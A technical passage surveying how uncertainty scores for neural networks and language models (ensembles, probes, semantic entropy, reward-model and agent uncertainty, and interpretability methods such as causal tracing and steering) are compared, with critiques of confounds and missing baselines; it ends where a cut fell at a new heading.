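An ensemble takes far more compute than a probe, so someone choosing between them needs to know which score better identifies a model's errors. Published comparisons often leave this unclear because the researchers scored different predictions, tested only on familiar data, or left out a simple baseline.

### A test procedure

1. Fix the predictions. Take one set of answers, such as those of a single model, and use every score to rank those same answers.
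2. Choose the target. It can be whether an answer is wrong, how large a numerical error is, or the true epistemic uncertainty if the true probabilities are available.
3. Hold out a shifted dataset. Nobody should use it to train a probe, pick a layer or set a threshold.
4. Compare each score with plain output confidence, such as the probability of the chosen answer.
5. Control for confounds, which are properties such as answer length that are related to both the score and the chance of error.

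Using the same predictions for each comparison matters because averaging an ensemble changes which answers are wrong. Suppose a single model makes 15 errors in 100 answers, and averaging it with four others corrects five of them. Averaging tends to correct errors on which the members disagree, so they probably agree on many of the ten that remain. Disagreement would then look worse at detecting the ensemble's errors than the single model's, even though the disagreement scores are the same. Accuracy after discarding the most doubtful answers is biased in the ensemble's favor, because the ensemble starts with fewer errors.

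The choice of target can change the conclusion too. A model that always answers "heat" when asked for one component of the fire triangle is never wrong, but its epistemic uncertainty is high because it gives almost no probability to fuel and oxygen. Errors are a suitable target when any acceptable answer will do, but the estimate should be tested against the KL term if the goal is to find out whether the model has learned the full range of answers.

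A score can look good only because it tracks answer length. Suppose half of a model's answers are short and half are long, and 10% of the short ones and 50% of the long ones are wrong. A score that only measures length would have an AUROC of 0.74, but among answers of the same length its AUROC would be 0.5. The total log probability of an answer has this problem because every extra token lowers it, and a probe may also pick up length from the hidden state. To check for this, researchers can report the AUROC of length alone, then compare wrong answers only with right answers of similar length. If length predicts errors, it is worth using, but measuring it doesn't require an ensemble. The same check works for subject, question format and anything else that is easy to record.

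A test also needs enough questions. With 50 errors and 50 correct answers, a score that is unrelated to error has an AUROC below 0.39 or above 0.61 about one time in twenty.

### Questions with one right answer and with several

Tomov and colleagues compared ensembles with probes on six language models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B. The three base models formed one ensemble and the three instruction-tuned models another, with mutual information as the score. The probes, which were either linear or small networks with two hidden layers, predicted the KL term from the hidden state at the last token of the question. They also tested scores based on each model's own output, including semantic entropy and the probability of the most likely answer.

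They used 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, each with one right answer, and two sets of questions with several, MAQA\* (468 questions) and AmbigQA\* (2,553). To calculate epistemic uncertainty on the last two, they needed the true probabilities $p^*$, which they estimated from English Wikipedia:

1. Rewrite each question so that it asks for exactly one answer.
2. Pick a keyword from the question and find passages that contain both the keyword and a candidate answer.
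3. Have a language model check that each passage states the fact. A passage calling Steve Jobs the CEO of Apple doesn't count as evidence that he founded it.
4. Use each answer's share of the confirmed passages as its probability, and drop any question for which some answer has no passages.

The models' own probabilities came from sampling thirty answers per question and grouping them by meaning. A correct answer that never appeared got a probability of 0.01, because zero would make the KL term infinite.

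They measure success by concordance, the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher score also has the higher epistemic uncertainty. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ranges below cover the six models or the two ensembles.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the most likely answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
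| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Two-layer probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the ensembles clearly beat the probes, but they did not always beat estimates from a single model's output. Semantic entropy reached 0.91 for base Gemma and 0.87 for base Qwen, compared with 0.85 for the ensemble of base models, which needs samples from all three. Plain confidence, the probability of the most likely answer, also beat the linear probe for five of the six models.

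On MAQA\*, the ensembles' performance fell to chance, and the linear probes did best or tied for best on every model. On AmbigQA\*, the methods differed little. Tomov and colleagues note that many AmbigQA\* questions have a true distribution concentrated almost entirely on one answer, which may be why scores that work on trivia were still somewhat useful there.

### Why disagreement fails when several answers are right

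Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, so when there is one right answer, high disagreement guarantees some epistemic uncertainty. Suppose there are two possible answers and the mutual information is 0.5. The entropy of the averaged prediction is then at least 0.5, so neither answer can have an averaged probability above 0.80. Whichever answer is right, the epistemic uncertainty is at least $-\ln 0.80 = 0.22$. Low disagreement does not guarantee low epistemic uncertainty, but well-trained models are rarely both confident and wrong.

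The guarantee does not hold when a question has several right answers. If three members each give 0.9 to a different component of the fire triangle and 0.05 to each of the other two, their mutual information is 0.70. Their averaged prediction gives each component one third. The true probabilities, estimated from Wikipedia, are 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen, so the epistemic uncertainty of the average is only 0.004. If heat were the only right answer, the same average would have an epistemic uncertainty of 1.10. Tomov and colleagues prove that epistemic uncertainty can be low at any level of disagreement, because the true distribution may coincide with the averaged prediction.

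The example also shows why it matters that Tomov and colleagues tested the ensemble's score against the error of its averaged prediction, but each probe against the error of one model. The three members above have epistemic uncertainties of 0.89, 0.86 and 1.06, so their disagreement overstates the error of the average but accurately reflects the error of each member. Members that disagree can't all match the truth, so their disagreement sets a minimum on their average error, however many answers are right. The KL-based measure that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used gives 0.934 here, and the members' average epistemic uncertainty is 0.938. Disagreement might therefore have done better on MAQA\* at predicting the errors of single models. Someone who plans to use the averaged prediction still has good reason to worry about Tomov and colleagues' result.

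The results for probes are empirical. The proofs cover the mutual information of an ensemble and scores computed from a model's output probabilities, so they don't rule out a better probe. Tomov and colleagues conclude that hidden states contain no additional information about epistemic uncertainty beyond the output, but their figures don't support this. On MAQA\*, the linear probe beat semantic entropy on all six models, by 0.04 to 0.07. With 468 questions, an uninformative score would land between 0.47 and 0.53 about 95% of the time, and every linear probe scored above that range. When Tomov and colleagues instead trained probes to separate epistemic uncertainty above and below $\ln 2$ for the three base models, the AUROCs on MAQA\* were 0.64 to 0.69, which is weak but better than chance.

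The probes had some advantage because they were trained on other questions from the same dataset, labelled with the true KL term. Such labels aren't available in ordinary use, and none of the probes was tested on a shifted dataset. But their training sets were small, with about 312 questions at a time on MAQA\*.

The number of right answers to a question is also a possible confound. The instruction-tuned models gave the same answer every time to most questions. Under these rules, a model that always outputs "Elsa" for the *Frozen* question has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.89, and one that always outputs "heat" for the fire-triangle question has 1.90. The difference comes mostly from the number of right answers. A probe could therefore beat chance by detecting which questions have many right answers, even if the hidden state contained no information about what the model had learned. Reporting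 the concordance of the number of right answers alone would show how much this matters.

Some of the drop from TriviaQA to the other datasets may come from the target, $p^*$, which is exact for trivia but for the ambiguous questions relies on the assumption that an answer's correct probability is its share of mentions. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach these shares as training data grows. Counts from two other text collections gave similar probabilities and results. Tomov and colleagues also allowed for noise in the counts, which lowered the concordance of semantic entropy for the base version of Gemma on MAQA\* from 0.55 to as little as 0.50. They take this as further support for their findings, but noise in the target pulls every score towards 0.5, including good ones.

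In their tests of the base version of Gemma 3, increasing the model's size from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters raised the concordance of semantic entropy from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but lowered it from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. Someone who tested only on trivia would conclude that the score improves with size. Small models often don't know any of the right answers and guess widely, so their high entropy reflects missing knowledge. When a large model gives a wide range of answers, those answers are more often correct.

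### Aleatoric and epistemic scores for images

An ensemble gives two numbers for each input, the members' average entropy and their mutual information, which researchers usually hope measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh tested this in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), using ImageNet classifiers and twelve methods that produce a set or distribution of predictions, including deep ensembles, dropout and networks with several heads. For every method, the rank correlation between the two numbers was between 0.78 and 0.99.

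Some correlation between mutual information and average entropy is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are less common in the training data and the classifier has more left to learn about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45, though they split the uncertainty differently. The rest probably arises because both numbers are computed from the same predictions. When all members assign nearly all probability to the same class, both numbers are close to zero. Mutual information can be high while average entropy is low only if members confidently predict different classes, which rarely happens with well-trained classifiers on ordinary images. So when an image has high mutual information, the individual members' predictions are usually uncertain too.

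This fits the finding by Abe and colleagues that disagreement rises with the uncertainty of individual networks. It also means that an ensemble adds little for detecting errors. Most methods that Mucsányi and colleagues tested had an error-detection AUROC within 0.014 of the baseline, the output of one ordinary network. Two evidential methods, which train a network to output a distribution over class probabilities, did considerably better. However, their classifiers were less accurate, and the advantage disappeared when the measure was accuracy after rejecting the most uncertain images.

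The representation-based scores were more specialised. The Mahalanobis distance was the best at distinguishing clean images from images with blur, noise and similar damage, but it could not separate right answers from wrong ones on clean images. It had also been trained on damaged images of the same severity, and it was no longer the best at the next level. The feature density of Mukhoti and colleagues, which matched a five-network ensemble on CIFAR-10, was the worst at detecting damage, with an AUROC of 0.675. The tasks differ, since the CIFAR-10 test used pictures from other collections and the ImageNet test used damaged pictures of familiar classes. For ensembles and similar methods, Mucsányi and colleagues tried fourteen ways of turning each set of predictions into a score and reported the best, which often did not measure disagreement.

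They suggest pairing scores from different sources. The Mahalanobis distance and the entropy of one network's output had a correlation of only 0.15. A low correlation alone is not enough to justify pairing two scores, because a random number would have an even lower one, but each of these scores was also useful for one of the two tasks. The entropy correlated somewhat with disagreement among human annotators, and the distance hardly did.

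Results on small images were a poor guide to results on large ones. On ImageNet, the AUROC for detecting errors stayed almost constant as damage reduced accuracy below 25%. On CIFAR-10, it fell along with accuracy. For nine of the thirteen tasks, the correlation between the methods' rankings on the two datasets was below 0.5. Much of the evidence for feature densities and deep ensembles comes from CIFAR-10, so it may not apply to larger problems.

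### Forces between atoms

In simulations of materials, a neural network can replace slow quantum-mechanical calculations. It predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms, and the slope of that energy gives the forces on the atoms. The training data comes from calculations, which have no measurement noise, so nearly all the uncertainty is epistemic. A single wrong force can push the atoms into an impossible arrangement from which the simulation doesn't recover.

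Tan, Urata and colleagues (2023), in *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials does not consistently outperform model ensembles*, compared an ensemble with three methods that use one network. One is a feature density like that of Mukhoti and colleagues, with 128 features. The other two change the network's output. Mean-variance estimation adds a predicted variance, and evidential regression predicts a whole distribution over the mean and variance. Tan and colleagues used three datasets:

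- Ten small organic molecules, with training and test arrangements drawn at random from the same simulations.
- Ammonia, with 78 training arrangements at energies up to 5 kcal/mol and 200 test arrangements at energies up to 100.
- Silica glass, with 1,590 training structures of 699 atoms each and 402 test structures that had much higher energies and forces.

On the small molecules, where the test data resembled the training data, evidential regression had the best average on every measure except calibration. Feature density had the worst averages, although the differences were within the error bars. On ammonia, the ensemble and feature density were best and mean-variance estimation was worst. Tan and colleagues attribute the reversal to the higher energies in the test set. On silica, all four methods ranked errors reasonably well, and the best method depended on the measure.

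They then tested the scores in active learning, where the uncertainty estimate determines which new data to collect. Starting from training structures, they moved the atoms step by step to increase the uncertainty, weighted by how probable each arrangement would be at a given temperature. Without the weighting, the search would tend towards arrangements that no simulation reaches. They ran accurate calculations on the resulting structures, added the results to the training data and retrained the networks.

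For ammonia, two rounds added 40 structures per method. Before this, 50% of simulations with the ensemble were stable, compared with 42% for evidential regression, 33% for feature density and 25% for mean-variance estimation. Feature density, which uses a single network, gained the most, rising 52 percentage points to 85%. The other three methods gained roughly 30 to 40 points, which put the ensemble at 80 to 90%, about the same as feature density. But only the ensemble accurately predicted the energy needed to turn the molecule inside out, a standard test for ammonia.

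For silica, the ensemble's simulations lasted much longer after the first round of new data. Simulations with feature density improved less, and those with evidential regression didn't improve. After another round, simulations with the first two methods became less stable again, even though their test errors had fallen. Ranking scores and average errors therefore can't replace testing a method in its intended use.

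The ensemble may have succeeded in these trials because it chose better new data or because averaging several networks gave more accurate forces. The ammonia results don't separate these causes, because the ensemble both chose the data and ran the simulations. To measure the value of the uncertainty estimate alone, one would train the same kind of single network on each method's chosen structures and, for comparison, on 40 structures chosen at random. For someone who only wants stable simulations, the results favour the ensemble whichever cause is responsible, though it takes about five times the training time and memory.

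### Reward models

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty:

- several small networks as heads on the embeddings of one fixed language model
- an ensemble of low-rank adapters, each with its own linear head
- dropout just before the last layer of a fine-tuned model
- a single linear head with the last-layer formula

This version of the formula, unlike the one Zhang and colleagues used, builds its matrix from the difference between the embeddings of the two answers in each comparison, so it counts only the information that the comparison provides.

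Each method gives an answer a reward $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, which define an interval from $r-\beta u$ to $r+\beta u$ with a chosen constant $\beta$. The model counts as confident about a comparison if the two intervals don't overlap. The ranking score then rewards confidence in right choices and penalises confidence in wrong ones:

$$\mathrm{RS}_\alpha=\frac{C_T}{T+\alpha F}-\frac{C_F}{F+\alpha T}$$

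$T$ and $F$ are the numbers of comparisons that the model gets right and wrong, $C_T$ and $C_F$ are the numbers of these on which it is confident, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. Three invented reward models, each tested on 100 comparisons, show how the score behaves:

| Reward model | Right | Confident and right | Wrong | Confident and wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful uncertainty | 80 | 60 | 20 | 5 | 0.58 |
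| Always confident | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 0.40 |
| More accurate, always confident | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0.62 |

A useful uncertainty estimate raises the score considerably when accuracy is equal. But a more accurate model with no uncertainty estimate can score higher still, because the score also depends on the accuracy of the predictions.

The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons, and tested it on RewardBench, a separate benchmark. They also trained on two other datasets, of 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. The base models were general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or Skywork models with up to 8 billion parameters, which other developers had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Adapters and dropout need more compute, so they were tested only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

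The last-layer formula scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it when the training data was UltraFeedback. Model size and the choice of base model mattered most. The two methods that rely on fixed embeddings did much better with a Skywork model than with a general one. With the general model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can change the embeddings. This is a reason not to rely on Zhang and colleagues' argument that the embeddings of a general language model are good enough for the last-layer formula. Increasing model size helped less as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

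Since the score depends heavily on accuracy, these findings may partly reflect which base models make better reward models, rather than which give better uncertainty estimates. The comparison of the four methods also omits an obvious baseline, in which every answer has the same $u$. The model would then count as confident whenever the two rewards differed by more than $2\beta u$, which is a threshold on plain output confidence. Running this baseline on each base model would show how much the estimated $u$ adds.

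The interval test can also misjudge a good estimate. Suppose the training data contains 99 comparisons with a difference of (0, 1) and $\lambda$ is 1. The matrix is diagonal with entries 1 and 100, so the answers (3, 1) and (3, 0) each have an uncertainty of about 3. With $\beta=1$, their intervals overlap unless the rewards differ by more than about 6. But the comparison depends only on the difference between the rewards, which has an uncertainty of $\sqrt{1/100}=0.1$. An ensemble has a similar problem if its members agree on every difference but one member gives all answers a higher reward. For this reason, the training loss in *RewardUQ* includes a penalty that keeps rewards centred near zero. Computing the uncertainty of the difference directly would avoid the problem in both cases.

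### Agents that act over many steps

A language-model agent carries out a task in steps, such as searching for documents, running code and reading the results. An uncertainty estimate can refer to the next step or to the whole run, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that good calibration for steps doesn't ensure good calibration for runs. Suppose an agent takes two steps and each is right 90% of the time, as the agent predicts. Its confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated, but the share of runs in which both steps are right depends on how the errors are related. That share is 81% if the errors are independent, 90% if they always occur together and 80% if they never do. Real errors are not independent, because each step builds on the results of earlier ones, and Lin and colleagues found such links between errors in the runs they recorded.

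In three experiments with four models and up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. Step number creates a problem similar to the one with answer length. If runs that reach step 40 usually fail, any score that rises with the step number will seem to predict failure.

Lin and colleagues also found that combining all steps in one calibration test can hide overconfidence late in a run. Suppose an agent always estimates its chance of success at 70%, and the true chance is 80% at an early checkpoint and 60% at a late one. If the test includes equal numbers of estimates from each checkpoint, the combined calibration error is zero, although the agent is overconfident by ten percentage points at the late checkpoint. Lin and colleagues therefore propose measuring calibration separately at several checkpoints.

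The step-number result is about confidence that agents state in words, not probes or ensembles. A probe that runs at every step needs the same step-number baseline, because the hidden state at step 40 follows a much longer history than the one at step 2, and the probe may just learn to distinguish early steps from late ones. Comparing successful and failed runs at the same step would remove any advantage from doing so.

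## Explaining where the uncertainty comes from

An uncertainty score can rank answers well by how likely they are to be wrong without explaining why a particular answer got its score. A doctor who receives an uncertain answer about a drug would want to know whether the question was vague, the patient was unusual, or the model lacked knowledge, because each problem has a different remedy. The model's maintainers need to know whether the score tracks the model's reliability or only something that tends to accompany errors, such as the step number in an agent's run.

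An input explanation identifies the part of the input that raises the uncertainty score, such as one blood test or one word. A component explanation identifies the layers, units or directions inside the network that carry the uncertainty. A causal explanation is stronger because it shows that changing those components changes the uncertainty, as measured by something other than the score. A component explanation is easy to mistake for a causal one.

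### Input features that cause disagreement

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) divides an ensemble's variance among the input features. The method starts with an ordinary attribution, which splits one network's prediction into a contribution from each feature. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, works backwards from the output and shares the prediction out among the units of each layer until it reaches the input. If the contributions add up to the prediction, the variance of the members' predictions is the sum of all the covariances between contributions:

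$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (y_m-\bar{y})^2=\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{Cov}(R_i,R_j)$$

Here $y_m$ is the prediction of member $m$, $\bar{y}$ is the average prediction, and $R_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$, which varies from member to member. The explanation therefore needs only one attribution per member. Three invented loan applicants show what it can reveal about two members that predict a risk score from income and debt:

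| Applicant | Member 1: income + debt | Member 2: income + debt | Variance from income | From debt | From the pair | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

For applicant A, the members disagree only about income. For applicant B, half of the variance comes from the pair of income and debt, because the member that gives more weight to income also gives more weight to debt. For applicant C, the members reach the same prediction for different reasons. Their disagreements about income and debt cancel, so the disagreement score is zero.

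The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 features, so its covariance matrix has 614,656 entries, and a person would have to group the pixels to make sense of the matrix. Attribution methods can also split the same prediction differently, so the explanation of the variance depends on which method is used.

Another kind of input explanation changes the input until the uncertainty falls. Antorán Cabiscol (2019), in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, introduced a method for this called CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations), which *Getting a CLUE* (2020) presents in a later form. It works as follows:

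1. Train a generative model on the same kind of data. The model learns to compress each input into a short code and to rebuild the input from the code.
2. Compress the uncertain input.
3. Adjust the code in small steps so that the predictor becomes less uncertain about the rebuilt input, with a penalty for moving far from the original.
4. Compare the original input with the result.

For a digit that could be a 4 or a 9, the result might be the same digit with the gap at the top closed. A search over raw pixels could lower the uncertainty through scattered changes that mean nothing to a person, whereas searching over the codes keeps to plausible images. The method also works on tabular data, where it could show a refused loan applicant which changes would lead to a confident approval. Antorán Cabiscol grouped similar explanations to find the main sources of uncertainty in a whole dataset.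 These groups might reveal that the dataset has too few examples of some kind of customer or is missing a measurement.

Nobody knows the right explanation for a real input, so Antorán Cabiscol tested CLUE on artificial data from another generative model. That model also supplied the true uncertainty of each altered input. CLUE compared well with the alternatives. Two weaknesses are that many different changes may lower the uncertainty and that each search is slow. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) therefore adds a search for several explanations within a fixed distance of the original code, and a faster variant that summarises the changes for whole groups of inputs.

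CLUE probably explains ambiguous inputs better than unfamiliar ones. A generative model trained on digits can only turn a picture of a shoe into a digit, and comparing the two images shows little more than that the shoe is not a digit. Antorán Cabiscol designed the method for Bayesian neural networks, but it only needs a score that changes smoothly with the input, so it could explain an ensemble's mutual information or a single network's feature density equally well.

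### The content of a disagreement

When the members of an ensemble write out their reasoning, a reader can examine what they disagree about. Jiang (2026), in *DISCOUQ*, ran five copies of Qwen3.5-27B with different instructions, such as to look for counterexamples or to verify each step. The copies answered 2,750 questions from four benchmarks and disagreed on 1,624 of them. For each disagreement, the same model read all five answers and rated six properties:

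- how much evidence the majority and minority shared
- how much new information the minority added
- how strong the minority's argument was
- how confidently the majority wrote
- how complex the reasoning was
- whether the two sides diverged early, midway or only at the conclusion

A logistic regression then used the ratings and the vote to predict whether the majority was right. Its average AUROC was 0.802, compared with 0.770 for the majority's share of the vote. It did better on three benchmarks, by 0.029 to 0.069, and worse by 0.030 on the fourth, where the majority was right 96% of the time, leaving few errors to learn from. The average ECE fell from 0.084 to 0.036. But the regression was trained on labelled answers, so a fairer comparison would also use those labels to rescale the vote share.

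The ratings distinguish between disagreements that look the same in a vote count. On yes-or-no questions that divided the copies, the majority was right 60% of the time when the two sides shared most of their evidence and diverged only at the conclusion. When they shared little evidence, it was right 25% of the time, though only eight questions were in that group. The most useful rating on this benchmark was how confident the majority's wording was. Leaving it out lowered the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.683, while leaving out any other rating Jiang lists lowered it by at most 0.007. Part of the gain therefore comes from how the majority writes rather than from the disagreement.

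The five copies have the same weights, so their disagreement reflects the instructions and the random choice of tokens, and can't show what a differently trained model would have learned. When Jiang replaced two of the copies with Llama-3.1-8B, disagreements became rarer, but the vote share became a better guide. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its AUROC rose from 0.798 to 0.881. The ratings also describe what the members wrote, and a model's written reasoning may not match the computation behind its answer.

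### Why an accurate probe may explain little

A probe's weights pick out a direction in the hidden state, but the network may not use that direction for anything, so the probe may not provide a component explanation. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers. The first is 1 if the network has recalled the fact it needs, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the question is about a famous person, and 0 otherwise. The answer depends only on the first number, but the two match on 90% of the questions the network answers correctly and 90% of those it answers incorrectly.

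A probe that reads only the fame number would have an AUROC of 0.9. Setting that number to 0 would make the probe flag every answer as doubtful, though the answers would stay the same. Setting the recall number to 0 would make the answers wrong without changing the probe's output. These two changes would expose the probe's reliance on fame more clearly than any test on ordinary questions from the same dataset.

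Control tasks are a check that takes less work. In one version, a researcher gives each person mentioned in the questions a random label, trains the same kind of probe to predict it, and tests the probe on new questions about the same people. If this probe predicts the random labels nearly as well as the original probe predicts errors, the original may only be identifying the person in each question. The test needs new questions because a linear probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit any labels for 2,000 training questions. Another control trains the probe on a copy of the network with random weights. The copy has learned nothing, so any success the probe has must come from the wording of the question.

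A probe can pass both controls and still detect something that the network does not use. Only an intervention can test whether the network uses it. Researchers can remove a component's output (ablation), replace a hidden state with one from another run (patching) or add a chosen direction to it (steering). After steering along the probe's direction $\mathbf{w}$, the probe's own score is not evidence of use, because adding $\lambda\mathbf{w}$ to the hidden state $\mathbf{a}$ raises $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}$ by $\lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$ whatever $\mathbf{w}$ represents. The researcher has to measure something else that depends on uncertainty, such as the semantic entropy of new answers or how often the model declines to answer. The effect also has to be compared with that of adding random vectors of the same length, because a large enough change in any direction will disrupt the output.

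### Components behind answers and confidence

In *SCIURus* (2025), Teplica, Liu and colleagues used interventions to test whether a network's answers and a probe's confidence depend on the same components. They studied eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, all since superseded. They sampled 32 answers to each training question, then trained a probe on the last layer's hidden state at the end of the question to predict the share that were correct.

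They first used a form of patching called causal tracing:

1. Run the model on a question such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?" Record every hidden state, the probability $m$ of the right answer's first token and the probe's output $p$.
2. Run it again with zeros in place of the input vectors for the name.
3. Repeat the second run many times, each time restoring the hidden state at one location from the first run, and record how far $m$ and $p$ recover.

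If the same locations matter for both, a restoration that brings $p$ halfway back should also bring $m$ halfway back:

$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Teplica and colleagues applied this to 100 questions, leaving out those where a model gave the right answer a probability of 0.05 or less. The formula usually explained more than 60% of the variation in $m$. To check that this was not due to chance, they shuffled the locations 1,000 times per question. In 403 of 414 tests, the real match was better than at least 95% of the shuffled ones.

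They also ablated layers one at a time on four other datasets. Predicting that accuracy would fall by as much as the probe's output changed did better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but the median $R^2$, the share of variation explained, was only 0.33. For Llama-2-13B-Chat on one dataset it was −0.81, much worse than predicting the same accuracy after every ablation. They also removed random sets of components and used regression to estimate each component's effect on accuracy and on the probe. The two effects were again related, with $R^2$ between 0.06 and 0.53.

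Teplica and colleagues conclude that the same parts of the network produce both the answer and the uncertainty. The experiments make it less likely that the probes only recognised types of question, because a question's type stays the same when a layer is missing. In 27 of the 38 combinations, the probe's average output after an ablation predicted the damaged model's accuracy better than chance.

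Both the answer and the probe's output come from the last layer, and both depend on information about the question's subject. Blanking out the name removes that information, and restoring it helps both. Two separate mechanisms that use the same information would produce much the same pattern. There is some evidence that the mechanisms are separate, since information about the answer and information about confidence often reached the last token in different layers. In a question about who owns Google Street View, restoring the word "Google" raised the probe's confidence but made the right answer less probable than it was with the name blanked out. Teplica and colleagues also acknowledge that ablating an early or late layer can damage the model's language in general. The study therefore supports an explanation of the probe in terms of the model's components, but not the claim that the network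 uses the probe's direction.

### Rival features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. People can often interpret these directions, called features, as concepts. In *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Harshavardhan (2026) proposes that when a model is uncertain, features for competing answers suppress each other. The test used Gemma-2-2B, a small model, and 400 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about named people, places and works. The model's answers varied across 20 attempts for half of the questions and were more consistent for the other half.

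Harshavardhan measured how strongly features were negatively correlated across the questions in each half. Of 13 layers, the halves differed significantly only at layers 0 and 12, with p-values of $5.3\times10^{-26}$ and $5.8\times10^{-5}$. These p-values are far too small because the test treats nearly 45,000 pairs among 300 features as independent, although they all rest on the same 200 questions per half. A difference as early as layer 0 may also reflect the wording of the questions, because PopQA covers topics such as occupations, birthplaces and capitals, and some topics produce more varied answers than others.

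The steering test pushed the hidden state at layer 10 from one rival feature towards the other. This changed 20% of answers, compared with 14% for a random direction, and the rival direction had the larger effect for 15 of 20 pairs. The random direction is a useful control, but the effect is small, and a changed answer does not necessarily mean that uncertainty changed. Rivalry predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.689, well below the 0.808 for the probability of the most likely token. The rivalry score might help identify which concepts compete, but it is a poor replacement for that probability.

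### Four kinds of doubt in a reasoning trace

Two studies from October 2026 use the Jacobian lens, a method that Gurnee and colleagues introduced earlier that year. A language model's last step assigns each token a direction, and the further the final hidden state lies along that direction, the more probable the token is. The lens finds the corresponding directions in earlier layers by measuring how small changes to a hidden state there affect the final hidden states at the same and later tokens, averaged over many texts. Moving a middle-layer state along the direction for "ambiguous" therefore tends to make the model more likely to write that word later.

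Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, use the lens to separate four kinds of uncertainty: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.

1. Take single-token words of doubt and of certainty from published lists and sort them into the four categories.
2. For each category, average the directions of the doubt words, average those of the certainty words, and subtract the certainty average from the doubt average.
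3. Adjust the four resulting directions so that they are at right angles to each other.
4. For every token of the model's reasoning, measure how far the hidden state points along each direction.

The result is a map that assigns each token a mixture of the four kinds of uncertainty. It requires no correctness labels, no training and no repeated answers. For a score, Braun and colleagues take the four measurements at the marker that ends the reasoning, rescale them to a vector $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1, and compute

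$$S=\big\lVert \ln\!\big(1+e^{2\mathbf{v}}\big)\big\rVert\times\bar{H}$$

where the logarithm and exponential apply to each entry of $\mathbf{v}$ and $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities during the reasoning. The first factor is 2.63 when the state points equally towards all four kinds of doubt and 0.63 when it points equally away from them. It can therefore change the final score about fourfold.

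They tested three reasoning models on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. Wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning, and length alone had an AUROC of 0.686. Braun and colleagues therefore also divided the answers into ten groups by length and averaged the AUROC within groups, which lowered the figure for length to 0.524. The other scores, with the same control, were:

| Score | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B | Magistral Small |
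|---|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 0.661 | 0.689 | 0.626 |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 0.658 | 0.686 | 0.635 |
| Direction towards doubt alone | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| Direction towards doubt × token entropy | 0.684 | 0.710 | 0.683 |

The product performed best for every model, so the hidden state contains some information about errors that token entropy misses. The gain over entropy was about 0.02 for two models and 0.06 for the third. With an AUROC near 0.7, many errors still receive low scores.

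The map is harder to judge than the score. Braun and colleagues compared pairs of prompts that differed in one kind of uncertainty without naming it, and found that the lens translated the difference into fitting words, such as "controversial" for conflicting evidence and "unable" for incompleteness. This is good evidence that the categories correspond to something in the model, but it doesn't show that the label on a given token is right. When Qwen3.5 answered a question about whether Hamlet loved Ophelia, the map shifted to conflicting evidence as the answer contrasted his love with his cruelty. That conflict is in the play, and the model may have been quite sure of it. The map also labelled the final word, "her", as general uncertainty for no obvious reason.

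Rescaling adds to the problem because it gives every hidden state a vector of length 1, even one that barely points along any of the four directions. As a result, even a token without any doubt receives a mixture of labels. One could test the map on questions whose source of uncertainty is known in advance, such as the ibuprofen question that leaves out the kind of pain, or one accompanied by two contradictory passages.

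Braun and colleagues also steered the models. Adding one of the directions made a model hesitate and lose confidence, even on simple questions. But each direction comes from words of doubt, so adding it should make the model write more such words even if the direction normally plays no part in handling uncertainty. It would be more convincing to show that removing the direction makes an uncertain model hedge less or decline fewer questions without changing what it knows.

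### Sensitivity to steering

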